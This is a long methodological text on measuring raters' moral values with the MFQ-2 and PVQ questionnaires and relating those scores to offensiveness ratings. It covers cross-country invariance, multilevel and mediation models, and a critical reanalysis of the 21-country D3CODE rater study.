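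The rule has another weakness, which affects all six foundations. A loading or intercept counts as different only if the difference is statistically significant. A real difference is less likely to reach significance in a small sample, so a questionnaire can pass partly because too few people answered it. With 1,000 people per country instead of 205, the loyalty foundation might well have failed.

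Most studies published since 2024 cover a single country, so they can support the structure of the MFQ-2 but can't show that averages are comparable between countries. One is the Turkish study that compared the MFQ-2 with the cooperation questionnaire, *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024). Another, *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025), analysed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers at one university in Ghana. It too found the six foundations, but only weak support for grouping them into individualizing and binding ones, which is another reason to score each separately. It also cites a study of American and British respondents in which loyalty split into loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's nation. This split is plausible, since someone can be devoted to her friends without being patriotic,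 and it would matter for ratings of jokes about a country.

*Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) describes a planned study of about 1,200 people that will include tests of invariance.

### Results for the PVQ

More cross-cultural research has used Schwartz's values questionnaires than moral foundations questionnaires. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of cross-cultural studies, identified 34 articles that measured Schwartz's values and 10 on moral foundations.

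Schwartz and Cieciuch ran the largest test of the PVQ-RR, analysing answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and 32 language versions. They counted a value as reliably measured in a group if its alpha was above .60, which is lenient but reasonable for a value measured by three statements. Fifteen of the 19 values met this standard in at least 41 groups. Independent thought met it in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in 4. The four higher-order values were reliable in all 49 groups, with alphas above .70.

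Schwartz and Cieciuch tested invariance by fitting a separate model for each higher-order value, covering the narrower values within it. The table gives each model's CFI.

| Higher-order value | Separate loadings and intercepts | Equal loadings | Equal loadings and intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | .953 | .947 | .877 |
| Conservation | .940 | .933 | .865 |
| Openness to change | .941 | .930 | .823 |
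| Self-enhancement | .941 | .923 | .803 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch conclude that configural and metric invariance held for self-transcendence, conservation and openness to change, though openness to change was borderline. Self-enhancement failed configural invariance on a different measure of fit, but it passed, and came close to metric invariance, once the model allowed for two pairs of similarly worded statements, such as the pair about having ambitions and being successful. Scalar invariance clearly failed for all four values.

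The self-enhancement model fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Arabs in Israel. Across the 49 groups, it tended to fit better where the Human Development Index, a measure of income, education and life expectancy, was higher (r = .55). Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people who face scarcity distinguish less between kinds of self-interest, such as success and wealth. Differences between the samples could also have contributed, since many were convenience samples and the average age ranged from 19 in Costa Rica to nearly 46 in South Africa.

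Schwartz and Cieciuch accept that their results rule out comparing averages between groups, but argue that metric invariance still lets researchers compare value hierarchies, the order in which each group ranks the values. The measurement equation makes this doubtful, because if the statements about tradition have higher intercepts in one country, tradition will move up that country's ranking even if people there care no more about it. Centring removes a shift that affects all 57 statements equally, but not one that affects only those about tradition.

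The results for other versions are similar. For the PVQ-21, *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* cites research in which the seven distinguishable values had metric but not scalar invariance. Comparing two neighbouring countries is easier. Among 1,204 people in Poland and Germany, the PVQ-40 reached partial scalar invariance for nine of the ten values and the PVQ-21 for only seven. "Partial" means that some of a value's intercepts were equal, which many researchers consider enough to compare averages. Within China, *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the PVQ-RR measured all 19 values consistently among 9,590 people, some as young as 11.

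### The MFQ-2 among raters in 21 countries

Davani and colleagues chose the MFQ-2 for their study of raters because its developers had validated it across cultures. This was a good reason to prefer it to the MFQ-1, but Atari and colleagues' 19-country test included only seven of the 21 countries in the rater study: Argentina, Egypt, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. In Argentina, all six purity intercepts differed. The test did not include Canada, the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, India or Singapore, which make up three of Davani and colleagues' eight regions.

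The languages match even less often. All of Davani and colleagues' raters answered in English, but Atari and colleagues used English in only two of the shared countries, New Zealand and Nigeria. The 19-country test therefore provides no evidence about the English questionnaire in 19 of the raters' 21 countries.

Using the same English wording everywhere could have made the scores more comparable, because it removes differences caused by translation and because fluent English speakers in Cairo and Tokyo may resemble each other more than Egyptians and Japanese people in general do. It could also have made them less comparable, because a second-language reader may know the dictionary meaning of "chastity" but miss its old-fashioned, religious tone. The raters' answers could help settle this, since there are 36 from each of 4,309 people. That is about 205 people per country on average, as in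 the 19-country test, although the samples from South Korea and Qatar were smaller than 100. *D3CODE* reports no invariance test.

Davani and colleagues compared average foundation scores between regions and concluded that care and purity help to explain regional differences in ratings. Both the comparison and the conclusion require scalar invariance. They also grouped raters from all the countries into six clusters with similar raw scores. If Egyptians tend to give higher answers than Germans for reasons unrelated to morality, the clusters will partly reflect nationality instead of moral concerns.

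Another of their analyses avoids most of these problems. Davani and colleagues split each rater's care and purity scores into the country's average and the rater's deviation from it. For one statement, the deviation is

(intercept + loading × rater's trait + error) − (intercept + loading × country's average trait)

= loading × (rater's trait − country's average trait) + error

Comparing raters within a country cancels out the intercept, so if raters with higher purity scores than their compatriots also give higher offensiveness ratings, a biased intercept can't be the reason. The loadings don't cancel out, so using one slope for all 21 countries assumes that they are roughly equal. This is plausible, because hardly any of the MFQ-2's loadings differed between the 19 countries.

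### What to do when averages aren't comparable

The safest approach is to study the link between scores and ratings within each country, or to use deviations from the country's average, as Davani and colleagues did. Researchers can answer most questions about why raters disagree this way. They usually can't determine whether a company's raters resemble its users unless both groups live in the same country and answered in the same language. Even then, they need to test whether the questionnaire works the same way for both groups.

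If a study needs to compare countries, researchers can calculate how large the bias would have to be to explain the result. The false gap in a six-statement score is the sum of the intercept differences divided by six. Suppose two countries differ by 0.5 on care, and a test finds intercept differences of 0.6 on one care statement and 0.4 on another, both in the same direction. These would produce a false gap of 1.0 / 6, or 0.17, leaving two thirds of the difference unexplained. Agreement bias could still account for the rest, so it makes sense to check whether the country that scores higher on care also scores higher on the other five foundations.

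When a test fails, Rudnev (2019), in *Alignment method for measurement invariance*, recommends trying to explain why, for instance through cognitive interviews, in which people describe how they understood each statement. If the interviews show that raters in Chile took "temple" literally and raters in Ireland took it as a metaphor, the researchers have a reason to leave that statement out. They shouldn't simply drop statements until the test is passed, because a purity score based on two statements about sex measures something much narrower than purity.

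### Checks for a new rater pool

Most of these checks need a few hundred people per group, so a company with 40 raters can't test invariance itself. It has to rely on published results for the same questionnaire, language and country, and make only the comparisons those results support.

1. Decide which comparisons the study needs. Relating scores to ratings within one country doesn't require equal intercepts, but comparing average scores between countries does.
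2. Before collecting the main data, ask a few raters from each country to explain the statements in their own words.
3. Recruit enough people in each group. Atari and colleagues consider 200 adequate for the MFQ-2, and more would be better. Merging several countries into a region is a poor way to reach this number, because it hides any differences between them.
4. Fit the intended structure in each country separately. With the PVQ-RR, test several neighbouring values together. As *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* explains, a model of one value with three statements always fits perfectly, so testing it alone proves nothing.
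5. Force the loadings to be equal. If the CFI drops by more than about .01, find out which statements are responsible before comparing slopes between countries.
6. Force the intercepts to be equal as well. If this fails, use the alignment method, and run a simulation if more than 25% of the loadings or intercepts differ.
7. Repeat the main analysis without the statements or countries that caused problems, and report both versions.
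8. Test other groups within the pool, such as men and women or ethnic groups. If some raters are bilingual, assign them at random to English or their first language. Any large difference between these two groups must then come from the language, because chance alone decided who answered in which.

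## Relating questionnaire scores to ratings

Suppose 100 raters in one country have answered the MFQ-2 and judged the same 40 chatbot responses for offensiveness. The company employing them wants to know whether raters with higher purity scores give higher offensiveness ratings. An ordinary regression would treat the 4,000 ratings as independent evidence about purity, although they come from only 100 people with one purity score each.

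### A multilevel model of one rating

A multilevel model allows for this grouping by dividing each rating into five parts:

rating = overall mean + slope × purity score + rater term + item term + error

The purity score here is how many standard deviations a person is above or below the average rater. The rater term is how much higher or lower someone rates than other people with the same purity score. The item term is how much more or less offensive raters in general find a response than the average response. The error term is the part of a rating that the other terms don't account for.

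Ana gave the joke about a prayer a 5. In this example, the overall mean is 2.5 and the slope for purity is 0.2 per standard deviation. If Ana's purity score is half a standard deviation above average, it adds 0.1 to her predicted rating. Her rater term is 0.9 because she also rates harshly for other reasons, and the joke's item term is −0.3 because most people find it mild. The predicted rating is 2.5 + 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 3.2, which leaves an error of 1.8. The purity term is the smallest in the equation.

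The software assumes that the 100 rater terms follow one bell curve around zero and the 40 item terms follow another. It estimates the width of each curve rather than estimating every term freely. Statisticians call such terms random intercepts. Saakyan and colleagues use the equation without any predictors as a baseline, then add predictors and test whether they improve the fit.

The equation treats the five-point scale as continuous, although the step from 1 to 2 may be bigger than the step from 4 to 5. This seems to make little difference. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) refitted one of their models treating the points only as ranked, and the new estimates correlated with the original ones at more than .91.

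### Why more ratings can't replace more raters

Let the variance of the rater terms be 0.4 and that of the error 1.0. If purity has little effect, the standard error of its slope is about

√[(0.4 + 1.0 / ratings per rater) / number of raters]

Collecting more ratings from each rater shrinks only the second term, because it makes the estimate of Ana's harshness more precise but doesn't add anyone with a different purity score. In each row of the table, all the raters judge the same items.

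| Raters | Ratings per rater | Total ratings | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 400 | 40,000 | 0.063 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 40,000 | 0.021 |

Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same 100 people hardly reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 4,000 ratings over 400 people almost halves it. A company with only 40 raters would have a standard error of about 0.10, so a slope of 0.2 would fall just short of statistical significance.

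A regression with item terms but no rater terms would put the first row's standard error at 0.019, less than a third of the correct figure. Maurer and colleagues found an error of the same size in real data when they reanalysed POPQUORN, in which 262 people each rated the offensiveness of about 50 Reddit comments. With item terms only, raters aged 25 to 29 gave ratings 0.30 points lower than the reference age group, with a standard error of 0.045 and a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Adding rater terms left the gap at 0.30 but raised the standard error to 0.16 and the p-value to .06. Every previously significant effect of age, race, gender and education lost significance in the same way. The estimates barely moved, so the effects may be real, but 262 people are too few to establish them.

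### What a values score can and can't explain

Researchers can divide the variance in ratings by its source. The invented figures below split the error variance of 1.0 into two parts.

| Source of variance | Amount | Share | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some items are more offensive than others | 0.6 | 30% | Features of the items |
| Some raters are harsher than others | 0.4 | 20% | A values score |
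| Raters react differently to particular items | 0.6 | 30% | A values score combined with features of the items |
| Slips and passing moods | 0.4 | 20% | Nothing stable |

Separating the last two rows requires some raters to judge the same items twice. If each rater judges each item only once, an analyst can't tell whether Ana's rating of a joke reflects a strong reaction or a misplaced click.

A values score on its own adds the same amount to every rating a person gives, so it can explain only the between-rater variance, which is 0.4 here. Saakyan and colleagues measure how much a predictor explains by the percentage reduction in this variance. A slope of 0.2 per standard deviation accounts for 0.2² = 0.04, which is 10% of the between-rater variance but only 2% of the total variance. A paper that reports just one of these percentages can make the same result look important or trivial. The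 measure is also rough, since adding a predictor slightly raised the estimated rater variance in one of Saakyan and colleagues' datasets.

Even a perfect score could not show who objects to what. For that, the model needs an interaction between the score and a feature of the items:

rating = … + a × purity + b × religious joke + c × purity × religious joke

"Religious joke" is 1 for jokes about religion and 0 otherwise. Suppose four of the 40 responses are such jokes, a is 0.15 and c is 0.50. The purity slope is then 0.15 for ordinary responses and 0.65 for religious jokes. A model without the interaction would give only the average slope, 0.2. The interaction explains only about 1% of the total variance because it concerns so few items, but developers may most need to know who objects to those items. It also raises the prediction for Ana's rating of the prayer joke by only about 0.2, so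 most of her 5 remains unexplained.

Maurer and colleagues found interactions of this type. In POPQUORN, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but hateful words raised older raters' ratings more than younger raters'. In a hate speech dataset, Hindu raters seemed to react unusually to misspellings and slang, but only because they happened to receive many non-hateful items containing them. Assigning items to raters at random makes such imbalances less likely.

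A model with an interaction should also include a random slope, which lets the reaction to religious jokes vary from rater to rater for reasons unrelated to purity. Without it, the estimate of the interaction looks more certain than it is, for the same reason that the estimate for purity does in a model without rater terms. Maurer and colleagues left out random slopes because their models had hundreds of predictors and already took days to run.

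### Slopes within and between countries

With raters from several countries, one slope can mix two different relationships. Researchers can separate them by splitting each person's score into the country's average and the person's deviation from it:

rating = … + between slope × country average + within slope × deviation + country term

The country term works like the rater term and accounts for everything else that people in a country share. Here is an invented example with three countries.

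| Country | Average purity | Rating by people half a point below it | Rating by people half a point above it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| C | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Within every country, raters who score one point higher on purity give ratings 0.2 higher on average. But a country whose average purity score is one point higher has an average rating 0.4 lower, perhaps because people in Country C read English insults as milder. A regression that ignored countries would give a slope of −0.04, and a researcher might conclude that purity doesn't matter. The between-country slope is also estimated from only three data points, one per country, regardless of how many raters each country has. A study of 4,000 raters in 21 countries would have only 21 data points for it.

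Some researchers enter the raw score and the country average instead of the deviation and the average. The two models make identical predictions, but one coefficient changes its meaning:

between × average + within × (score − average) = within × score + (between − within) × average

The coefficient of the raw score is still the within slope, 0.2. The coefficient of the country average is now the difference between the slopes, −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6. It compares people who have the same purity score but live in different countries. Someone who scores 3.0 gives a rating of 2.7 in Country A and 2.1 in Country C, where average purity is one point higher.

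If this coefficient isn't significant, the two slopes may be similar, and the country average may still predict ratings well. Davani and colleagues describe splitting scores into average and deviation, but they list the raw score and the average as the variables in their regression. Their non-significant country effects therefore don't necessarily mean that country averages fail to predict ratings.

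### How noise weakens a correlation

Measurement error in either variable pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the ratings)

The reliability of a rater's average rating rises with the number of items the person judged. With the variances above, it is 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.0/40) = .94 for 40 ratings and .67 for five. The purity score has a reliability of about .82. If the true correlation between purity and harshness is .30, researchers will observe about .26 with 40 ratings per person and .22 with five.

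If tradition has the same true correlation with harshness as purity does, but researchers measure it with the PVQ-21, where its alpha is .40, they will observe a correlation of .18. Purity will then appear to explain twice as much variance as tradition (6.9% against 3.4%), only because the MFQ-2 has more statements for each score.

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without measurement error. This correction is useful for studying whether a value matters for judgment, but not for a company that wants to predict ratings from the scores it has, because those scores contain the error. The correction also multiplies the margin of error along with the correlation, and it assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a habit of picking high numbers affects both measures, the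 observed correlation may already be too high. A multilevel model separates out the noise in the ratings, but noise in the values score still biases its slopes.

### Mediation: from region to values to ratings

With mediation analysis, researchers estimate how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Suppose raters in one region give ratings 0.40 points higher than raters in a second region, and their care scores are half a standard deviation higher. If a one-standard-deviation increase in care raises ratings by 0.20 points among raters from the same region, the indirect effect through care is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 points, a quarter of the gap. The remaining 0.30 points are the direct effect of region.

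Interpreting the indirect effect of 0.10 as causal requires strong assumptions. Nothing outside the model must affect both care scores and ratings. If the whole 0.2 slope came from raters who favour high numbers on every scale, the true indirect effect would be zero, however small the estimate's p-value. A religious upbringing could also raise both, and it is hard to deal with even if researchers measure it, because it differs between regions and controlling for it would remove part of region's effect. The regional samples must also be alike in other respects, such as age. Finally, the gap in care scores must be real, which again depends on whether averages can be compared across countries.

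Davani and colleagues used this method to explain regional differences in offensiveness ratings, testing each of the six foundations separately. Because the foundations are correlated, a test of care alone picks up some of the effect of purity, and the indirect effects from separate tests don't add up to the total indirect effect. Putting all six into one model avoids this, although the individual estimates become less precise.

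The order of the variables must also be right. A person's care score can't change which region they live in, but the order is much less obvious when politics replaces region. *Moral Foundations Predict Perceptions of Moral Permissibility*, a study of American students' views on breaking COVID-19 rules, puts political ideology first and moral foundations in the middle. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* puts foundations first and social ideologies in the middle. Its model fitted better than the reversed version, but the paper acknowledges that only experiments or repeated measurements could confirm the direction. This caution is justified because, with only three variables measured once, both orders fit the data equally well.

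### Does ideology shape foundations scores?

Kevin Smith and colleagues asked Australian twins about morality and politics twice, about two years apart. The twins' moral foundations scores changed considerably, and these changes explained little of the change in their political attitudes. Smith and colleagues used these results to challenge moral foundations theory's view that the foundations are a source of political views.

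Haidt, in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, blamed the twin study's questionnaire. The first round had only two statements for each foundation, against 23 for ideology. In his own data from 28,596 people, cutting each foundation from six statements to those two lowered the average alpha from .74 to .53 and the average correlation with ideology from .45 to .29. According to the attenuation formula, lower reliability alone would have reduced the correlation only to about .38, so the two statements were also a poorer choice of content. Both problems make the twin study weak evidence about stability.

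*Ideology Justifies Morality* (Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, 2019) tried to answer the objection with three panel datasets from two countries, in which the same people answered several times. Researchers can use such data to test how well people's earlier ideology predicts their later foundations scores, and vice versa. According to Penn State, ideology was two or three times better as a predictor. Hatemi and colleagues found no sign that poor measurement explained this, but they claim only "some evidence" about direction, and Hatemi warned that prediction doesn't prove causation.

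Whichever measure contains more noise will predict less well, even if it measures the true cause. *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* (2020) treats the lower stability of foundations scores as evidence against innate foundations, but a noisy questionnaire would give unstable scores even if people's morals never changed. *Are Cross-Lagged Effect Estimates Larger in the Traditional Cross-Lagged Panel Model* explains that conclusions can also depend on the choice of panel model, since some models separate lasting differences between people from changes within a person and the traditional one doesn't.

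Evidence from election campaigns suggests influence in both directions. *Moral Leadership in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Kidd and Vitriol, 2021) followed 390 supporters of Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton from July to November. Republicans' own moral foundations scores moved towards what they took to be Trump's morals, and their view of Trump's morals moved towards their own. Democrats mainly changed their view of Clinton's morals. The paper also cites a 2018 experiment by Ciuk in which partisan cues changed people's endorsement of some foundations. That experiment is better evidence of cause than any panel study, but a brief shift in answers doesn't show that people's morality changed lastingly.

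Part of the problem may be that questionnaires leave open whom a moral statement is about, so someone who answers a general statement about loyalty may have a particular group in mind. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* (2018) describes another experiment, in which researchers added a group to every statement of the MFQ-1, for example by asking about justice for liberals, for conservatives or for middle-class people. It reports that the link between ideology and foundation scores depended on the group.

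Defenders of the theory can cite Zakharin and Bates (2022), whose twin studies, with 2,020 people in total, found significant heritability for two broad moral factors, individualizing and binding. This counters the claim that moral concerns have no genetic basis, but it doesn't settle whether moral concerns or ideology comes first, because ideology is partly heritable too. That question is still open. *Which Comes First*, an April 2026 conference paper, describes a new test with a panel from the 2024 US election.

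Political ideology probably affects moral foundations scores to some extent, at least in American election years, but nobody has shown that this effect is larger than the reverse. The direction matters when researchers analyse ratings. Suppose the slope of ratings on purity scores is 0.20 without ideology in the model and 0.12 with it. If ideology comes first, it is a common cause of purity scores and ratings, and 0.12 is the better estimate of purity's effect. If purity comes first, its full effect is 0.20, of which 0.08 passes through ideology. Because the order is uncertain, reporting both slopes is more honest than reporting only one.

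### Testing many values at once

If none of the 19 basic values affects ratings, a researcher who tests each one at the .05 level has a 62% chance of at least one significant result, assuming the tests are independent. If the researcher tests each value separately on ten kinds of rated item, an average of nine or ten of the 190 results will be significant by chance.

One safeguard against false positives is to test first whether adding all the values together improves the model. A likelihood-ratio test compares the fit of the models with and without the values and gives one p-value for the whole set. For the individual values, the strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the .05 threshold by the number of tests. Saakyan and colleagues use the milder Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit, equal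 to its rank divided by the number of tests, times .05. The researcher finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

| Foundation | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .001 | .008 | Yes |
| Purity | .012 | .017 | Yes |
| Authority | .020 | .025 | Yes |
| Loyalty | .045 | .033 | No |
| Equality | .300 | .042 | No |
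| Proportionality | .600 | .050 | No |

Four foundations would count as significant without a correction, but only care would with Bonferroni. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is designed to keep false positives to an average of 5% of the results accepted as significant, which is sensible for a first search. Bonferroni is better if even one false positive would be a serious problem, for instance if a company planned to select raters by their score on that foundation.

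Maurer and colleagues, who had up to 1,652 effects in one model, instead used a horseshoe prior. This statistical assumption pulls small or uncertain effects strongly towards zero and leaves large, clear ones almost unchanged. Neither method can correct for tests that researchers ran and didn't report. Researchers can best guard against that by writing down the values, item categories and exclusion rules before they see the ratings.

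### Checking results on new raters

A result that holds only for the original raters is of little use, because the company will hire others. Maurer and colleagues tested whether their results held across raters by randomly splitting the raters in Davani and colleagues' dataset into two groups and fitting the same model to each. About half of the effects they found, including that of care, appeared in both groups. Some of the others may still be real, since each group had less data, which makes effects harder to detect. Both groups judged the same comments, so the test doesn't show whether the effects hold for new texts.

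Another check is to fit the model to 80% of the raters and predict the ratings of the remaining 20% from their values scores. The split must be by rater, because if a researcher sets aside a random fifth of the ratings instead, most of each rater's ratings stay in the data used to fit the model. The model can then predict the rest from that rater's known harshness, and its accuracy doesn't measure how well it would predict a new rater's ratings. Comparing the predictions with those of a model that has the same item terms but no values scores shows how much the values add.

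Questionnaire scores will usually improve predictions of ratings only slightly. In the invented example, the purity score explains 10% of the between-rater variance. For a new rater judging familiar items, using that score reduces the variance of the prediction error from 1.40 to 1.36, so the typical error falls from 1.18 points to 1.17.

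## Moral foundations and offensiveness ratings in 21 countries

Davani and colleagues recruited 4,309 raters in 21 countries to find out why people in different parts of the world disagree about offensive language. They grouped the countries into eight regions: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa, the Arab countries, India with Singapore, and a "Sinosphere" of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Each person rated 40 online comments for offensiveness and then answered the MFQ-2. They released the data as D3CODE, which has allowed others to reanalyse it.

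### What the raters judged

The 4,554 comments came from two collections that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had released for training toxicity classifiers. Half were ones that Jigsaw's original raters tended to disagree about, 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% expressed moral sentiments. Each person rated 35 of these comments, plus five attention checks, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. Half of the raters received a definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned profanity and vulgarity meant to insult someone, while the others relied on their own understanding of the term.

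People wrote all of these comments, so the study contains no ratings of AI outputs. It bears directly on safety classifiers, because developers train them on comments like these, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots. Someone who reads an insult in a comment section can blame the person who wrote it, and may react differently to the same words from a machine. An offensive chatbot response may also be a politely worded stereotype, which has fewer obvious signs of offensiveness than open abuse. Raters with a strong concern for care might react just as much to such responses, or more, but this study can't show whether they do.

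Davani and colleagues picked comments that divide people, which probably made differences between raters look larger than they would be in a random sample of chatbot responses. Most chatbot responses offend hardly anyone, so raters have little to disagree about.

### Differences between regions and between people

In the data files that Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) released, ratings run from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). Raters in the Arab countries gave the highest ratings on average (1.19), followed by those in Latin America (1.13). Raters in Oceania and the Sinosphere gave the lowest (0.80 each). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly.

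The widest gap, 0.39 points, is modest. It is about 0.3 of a standard deviation, since ratings within those four regions had standard deviations between 1.19 and 1.48. The gap doesn't seem to come from the make-up of the samples, because controlling separately for age, gender and socio-economic status hardly changed the regional differences. Different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement either. The F statistic, which compares differences between groups with what chance would produce, was 18.95 among raters without a definition and still 15.22 among those who received one.

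Davani and colleagues then divided the variance in ratings by source. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. The remaining 57% reflects differences between the comments, people's reactions to particular comments, and noise.

The 39.5% covers everything that makes one person's ratings higher than another's, not only moral values. It includes how people use the scale, how well they understand English insults and whether they care about the task. Everyone rated all their comments in one sitting, so it also includes temporary differences such as a bad mood. To learn how much of the 39.5% has to do with morality, we need the slopes for the foundation scores.

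### How much care and purity explain

Within countries, raters who scored one point higher on care gave offensiveness ratings 0.14 points higher on average. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points. Both differences are statistically significant (p < .001).

A full point is a large difference on care, because most people score high. Within the 19 countries where Atari and colleagues tested the MFQ-2, care scores had an average standard deviation of 0.74. The spread was similar (0.70 on a six-point scale) among 1,282 Norwegians who answered the MFQ-1, according to *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026). A typical difference in care is therefore worth

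0.14 × 0.74 = 0.10 rating points

Over 35 comments, this amounts to rating three or four of them one step higher. The next table compares this with the other sources of variation. It uses an assumed standard deviation of 1.3 for ratings, roughly the average of the four regional figures, and the spread of care and purity scores from Atari and colleagues.

| Source | Typical difference in rating points | Share of the variance in ratings |
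|---|---|---|
| All differences between individuals | 0.82 | 39.5% |
| of which care | 0.10 | 0.6% |
| of which purity | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| Country | 0.22 | 2.9% |
| Region | 0.11 | 0.7% |

Care accounts for about 1.6% of the variance between individuals. Measurement error in the care score has little effect on this figure, because the score's reliability is about .90.

The slope for purity is only 0.05, and overlap between the purity statements and the rating task should have inflated even that. One of the six statements is about being upset by foul language, which is close to what the raters were judging, and the definition given to half of them mentioned profanity. Ana's purity score is 0.84 points higher than Ben's, and her average rating of the four chatbot responses was 2.25 points higher. At this slope, the difference in purity would explain 0.04 of those 2.25 points.

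An average over all comments could hide stronger links between moral foundations and offensiveness ratings for some kinds of comment. A person with a high purity score may be offended by a comment that mocks a religion but not by one that condemns gay couples, while a person with a low score may react the opposite way, so the two effects would partly cancel out. This is a real possibility because 40% of the comments mention such groups. Testing it would require separate slopes for different kinds of comment.

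### Do moral concerns explain the gaps between regions?

Davani and colleagues ran a separate mediation analysis for each foundation and found significant indirect effects for care (−0.034) and purity (−0.007). An indirect effect normally compares two groups, but the paper gives one figure per foundation for all eight regions and doesn't specify the comparison, so the minus signs are hard to interpret. In size, the care effect would be about 9% of the widest regional gap (0.39 points) and the purity effect about 2%.

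The F statistics for the foundation scores help to explain why these effects are so small. They imply that region accounts for 25% of the variance in purity scores, which have little to do with the ratings, but only 5% of the variance in care scores, which are more closely related to the ratings. The large regional differences in purity may also be partly an artefact, because purity averages were the least comparable across countries in Atari and colleagues' test.

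The indirect effects suggest that the link between foundation scores and offensiveness ratings does not come entirely from raters who tend to pick high numbers. Region explains about 20% of the variance in loyalty scores and 14% in authority scores, far more than in care scores. If a habit of picking high numbers had raised both the foundation scores and the ratings, loyalty and authority should have had indirect effects at least as large as that of care, but neither had a significant one. The attention checks would also have removed some of the raters with this habit.

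The link between care scores and offensiveness ratings also varied by region. It was most positive in the Arab countries, while in the Sinosphere people with higher care scores tended to give lower ratings. Davani and colleagues attribute this reversal to their Chinese sample.

### The Chinese sample

China's 176 raters gave an average rating below 0.6, while the averages in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina were all above 1.2. Davani and colleagues suggest that Chinese norms about language or the sample's unusual age mix could explain the low average. Age is unlikely to be the main reason, because controlling for it changed the regional differences very little. Careless answering is another possibility, since a rater who clicks "not offensive at all" on nearly everything can still pass the attention checks.

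The researchers repeated their main analyses without the raters from China. The regional differences remained, the indirect effect of care grew from −0.034 to −0.043, and the indirect effect of purity doubled to −0.015. This slightly strengthens the evidence that moral concerns play a role, though the effects are still small.

Conclusions about countries are much more fragile. Davani and colleagues tested whether raters in countries culturally closer to the United States give lower offensiveness ratings. Across all 21 countries, the link was not significant (p = .18). Excluding China, which supplied 4% of the raters, made the link stronger and clearly significant (p = .005).

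The same caution applies to their tests of six national characteristics devised by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. Four of them predicted ratings significantly. For example, people in more individualistic countries found more comments offensive. This fits poorly with the lower ratings in countries that resemble the United States, which are often individualistic. Such inconsistencies are to be expected when researchers test many characteristics on only 21 countries.

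### Do personal values matter more than national ones?

According to the paper's abstract, raters' moral values play "a far more important role" in their perceptions of offensiveness than geo-cultural distinctions do. Part of the evidence is that a rater's deviation from the national average on care significantly predicted ratings, while the national average did not (p = .087).

But the slope for the national average was 0.27, almost twice the slope of 0.14 for personal deviations. It was not statistically significant because it is estimated from 21 countries, while the personal slope is estimated from 4,309 people. Its p-value implies a 95% margin of about ±0.31, so the true slope could be anywhere from just below zero to 0.58. This range includes 0.14, so the data don't show whether the national slope differs from the personal one.

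The paper also leaves unclear whether its regression used raw scores or deviations from the national average, and the national slope depends on that choice.

| Variables in the regression | Personal slope for care | National slope for care |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation and national average | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Raw score and national average | 0.14 | 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41 |

The estimated national slope is larger on either reading. For purity, the personal slope is 0.05 and the national slope is either 0.05 or 0.10, with a margin of about ±0.16.

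The claim is more plausible if limited to care, where personal scores probably explain somewhat more than regional averages. Average care scores differ so little between regions (a standard deviation of roughly 0.18) that even a slope of 0.41 would produce differences of only 0.07 rating points. Differences in care between people from the same country correspond to 0.10 points.

This doesn't support the broader claim about geo-cultural distinctions, because countries differ in much more than their average concern for care. Country accounts for 2.9% of the variance in ratings and personal care scores for about 0.6%, so where a person lives predicts their ratings better than their care score does. Individual differences are large, at 39.5%, but the MFQ-2 measures little of what explains them.

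### Six moral clusters

In *D3CODE*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Davani and colleagues also compared values with regions by using an algorithm to group raters with similar scores on all six foundations into six clusters. One cluster agreed strongly with all the foundations, and most of its members lived in India, Singapore, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. The smallest cluster agreed least with most of the foundations and consisted mainly of people from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere.

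If moral concerns shape judgments of offensiveness more than region does, people in the same moral cluster should agree with each other more than people in the same region do. For each group, Davani and colleagues divided the agreement among its members by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders.

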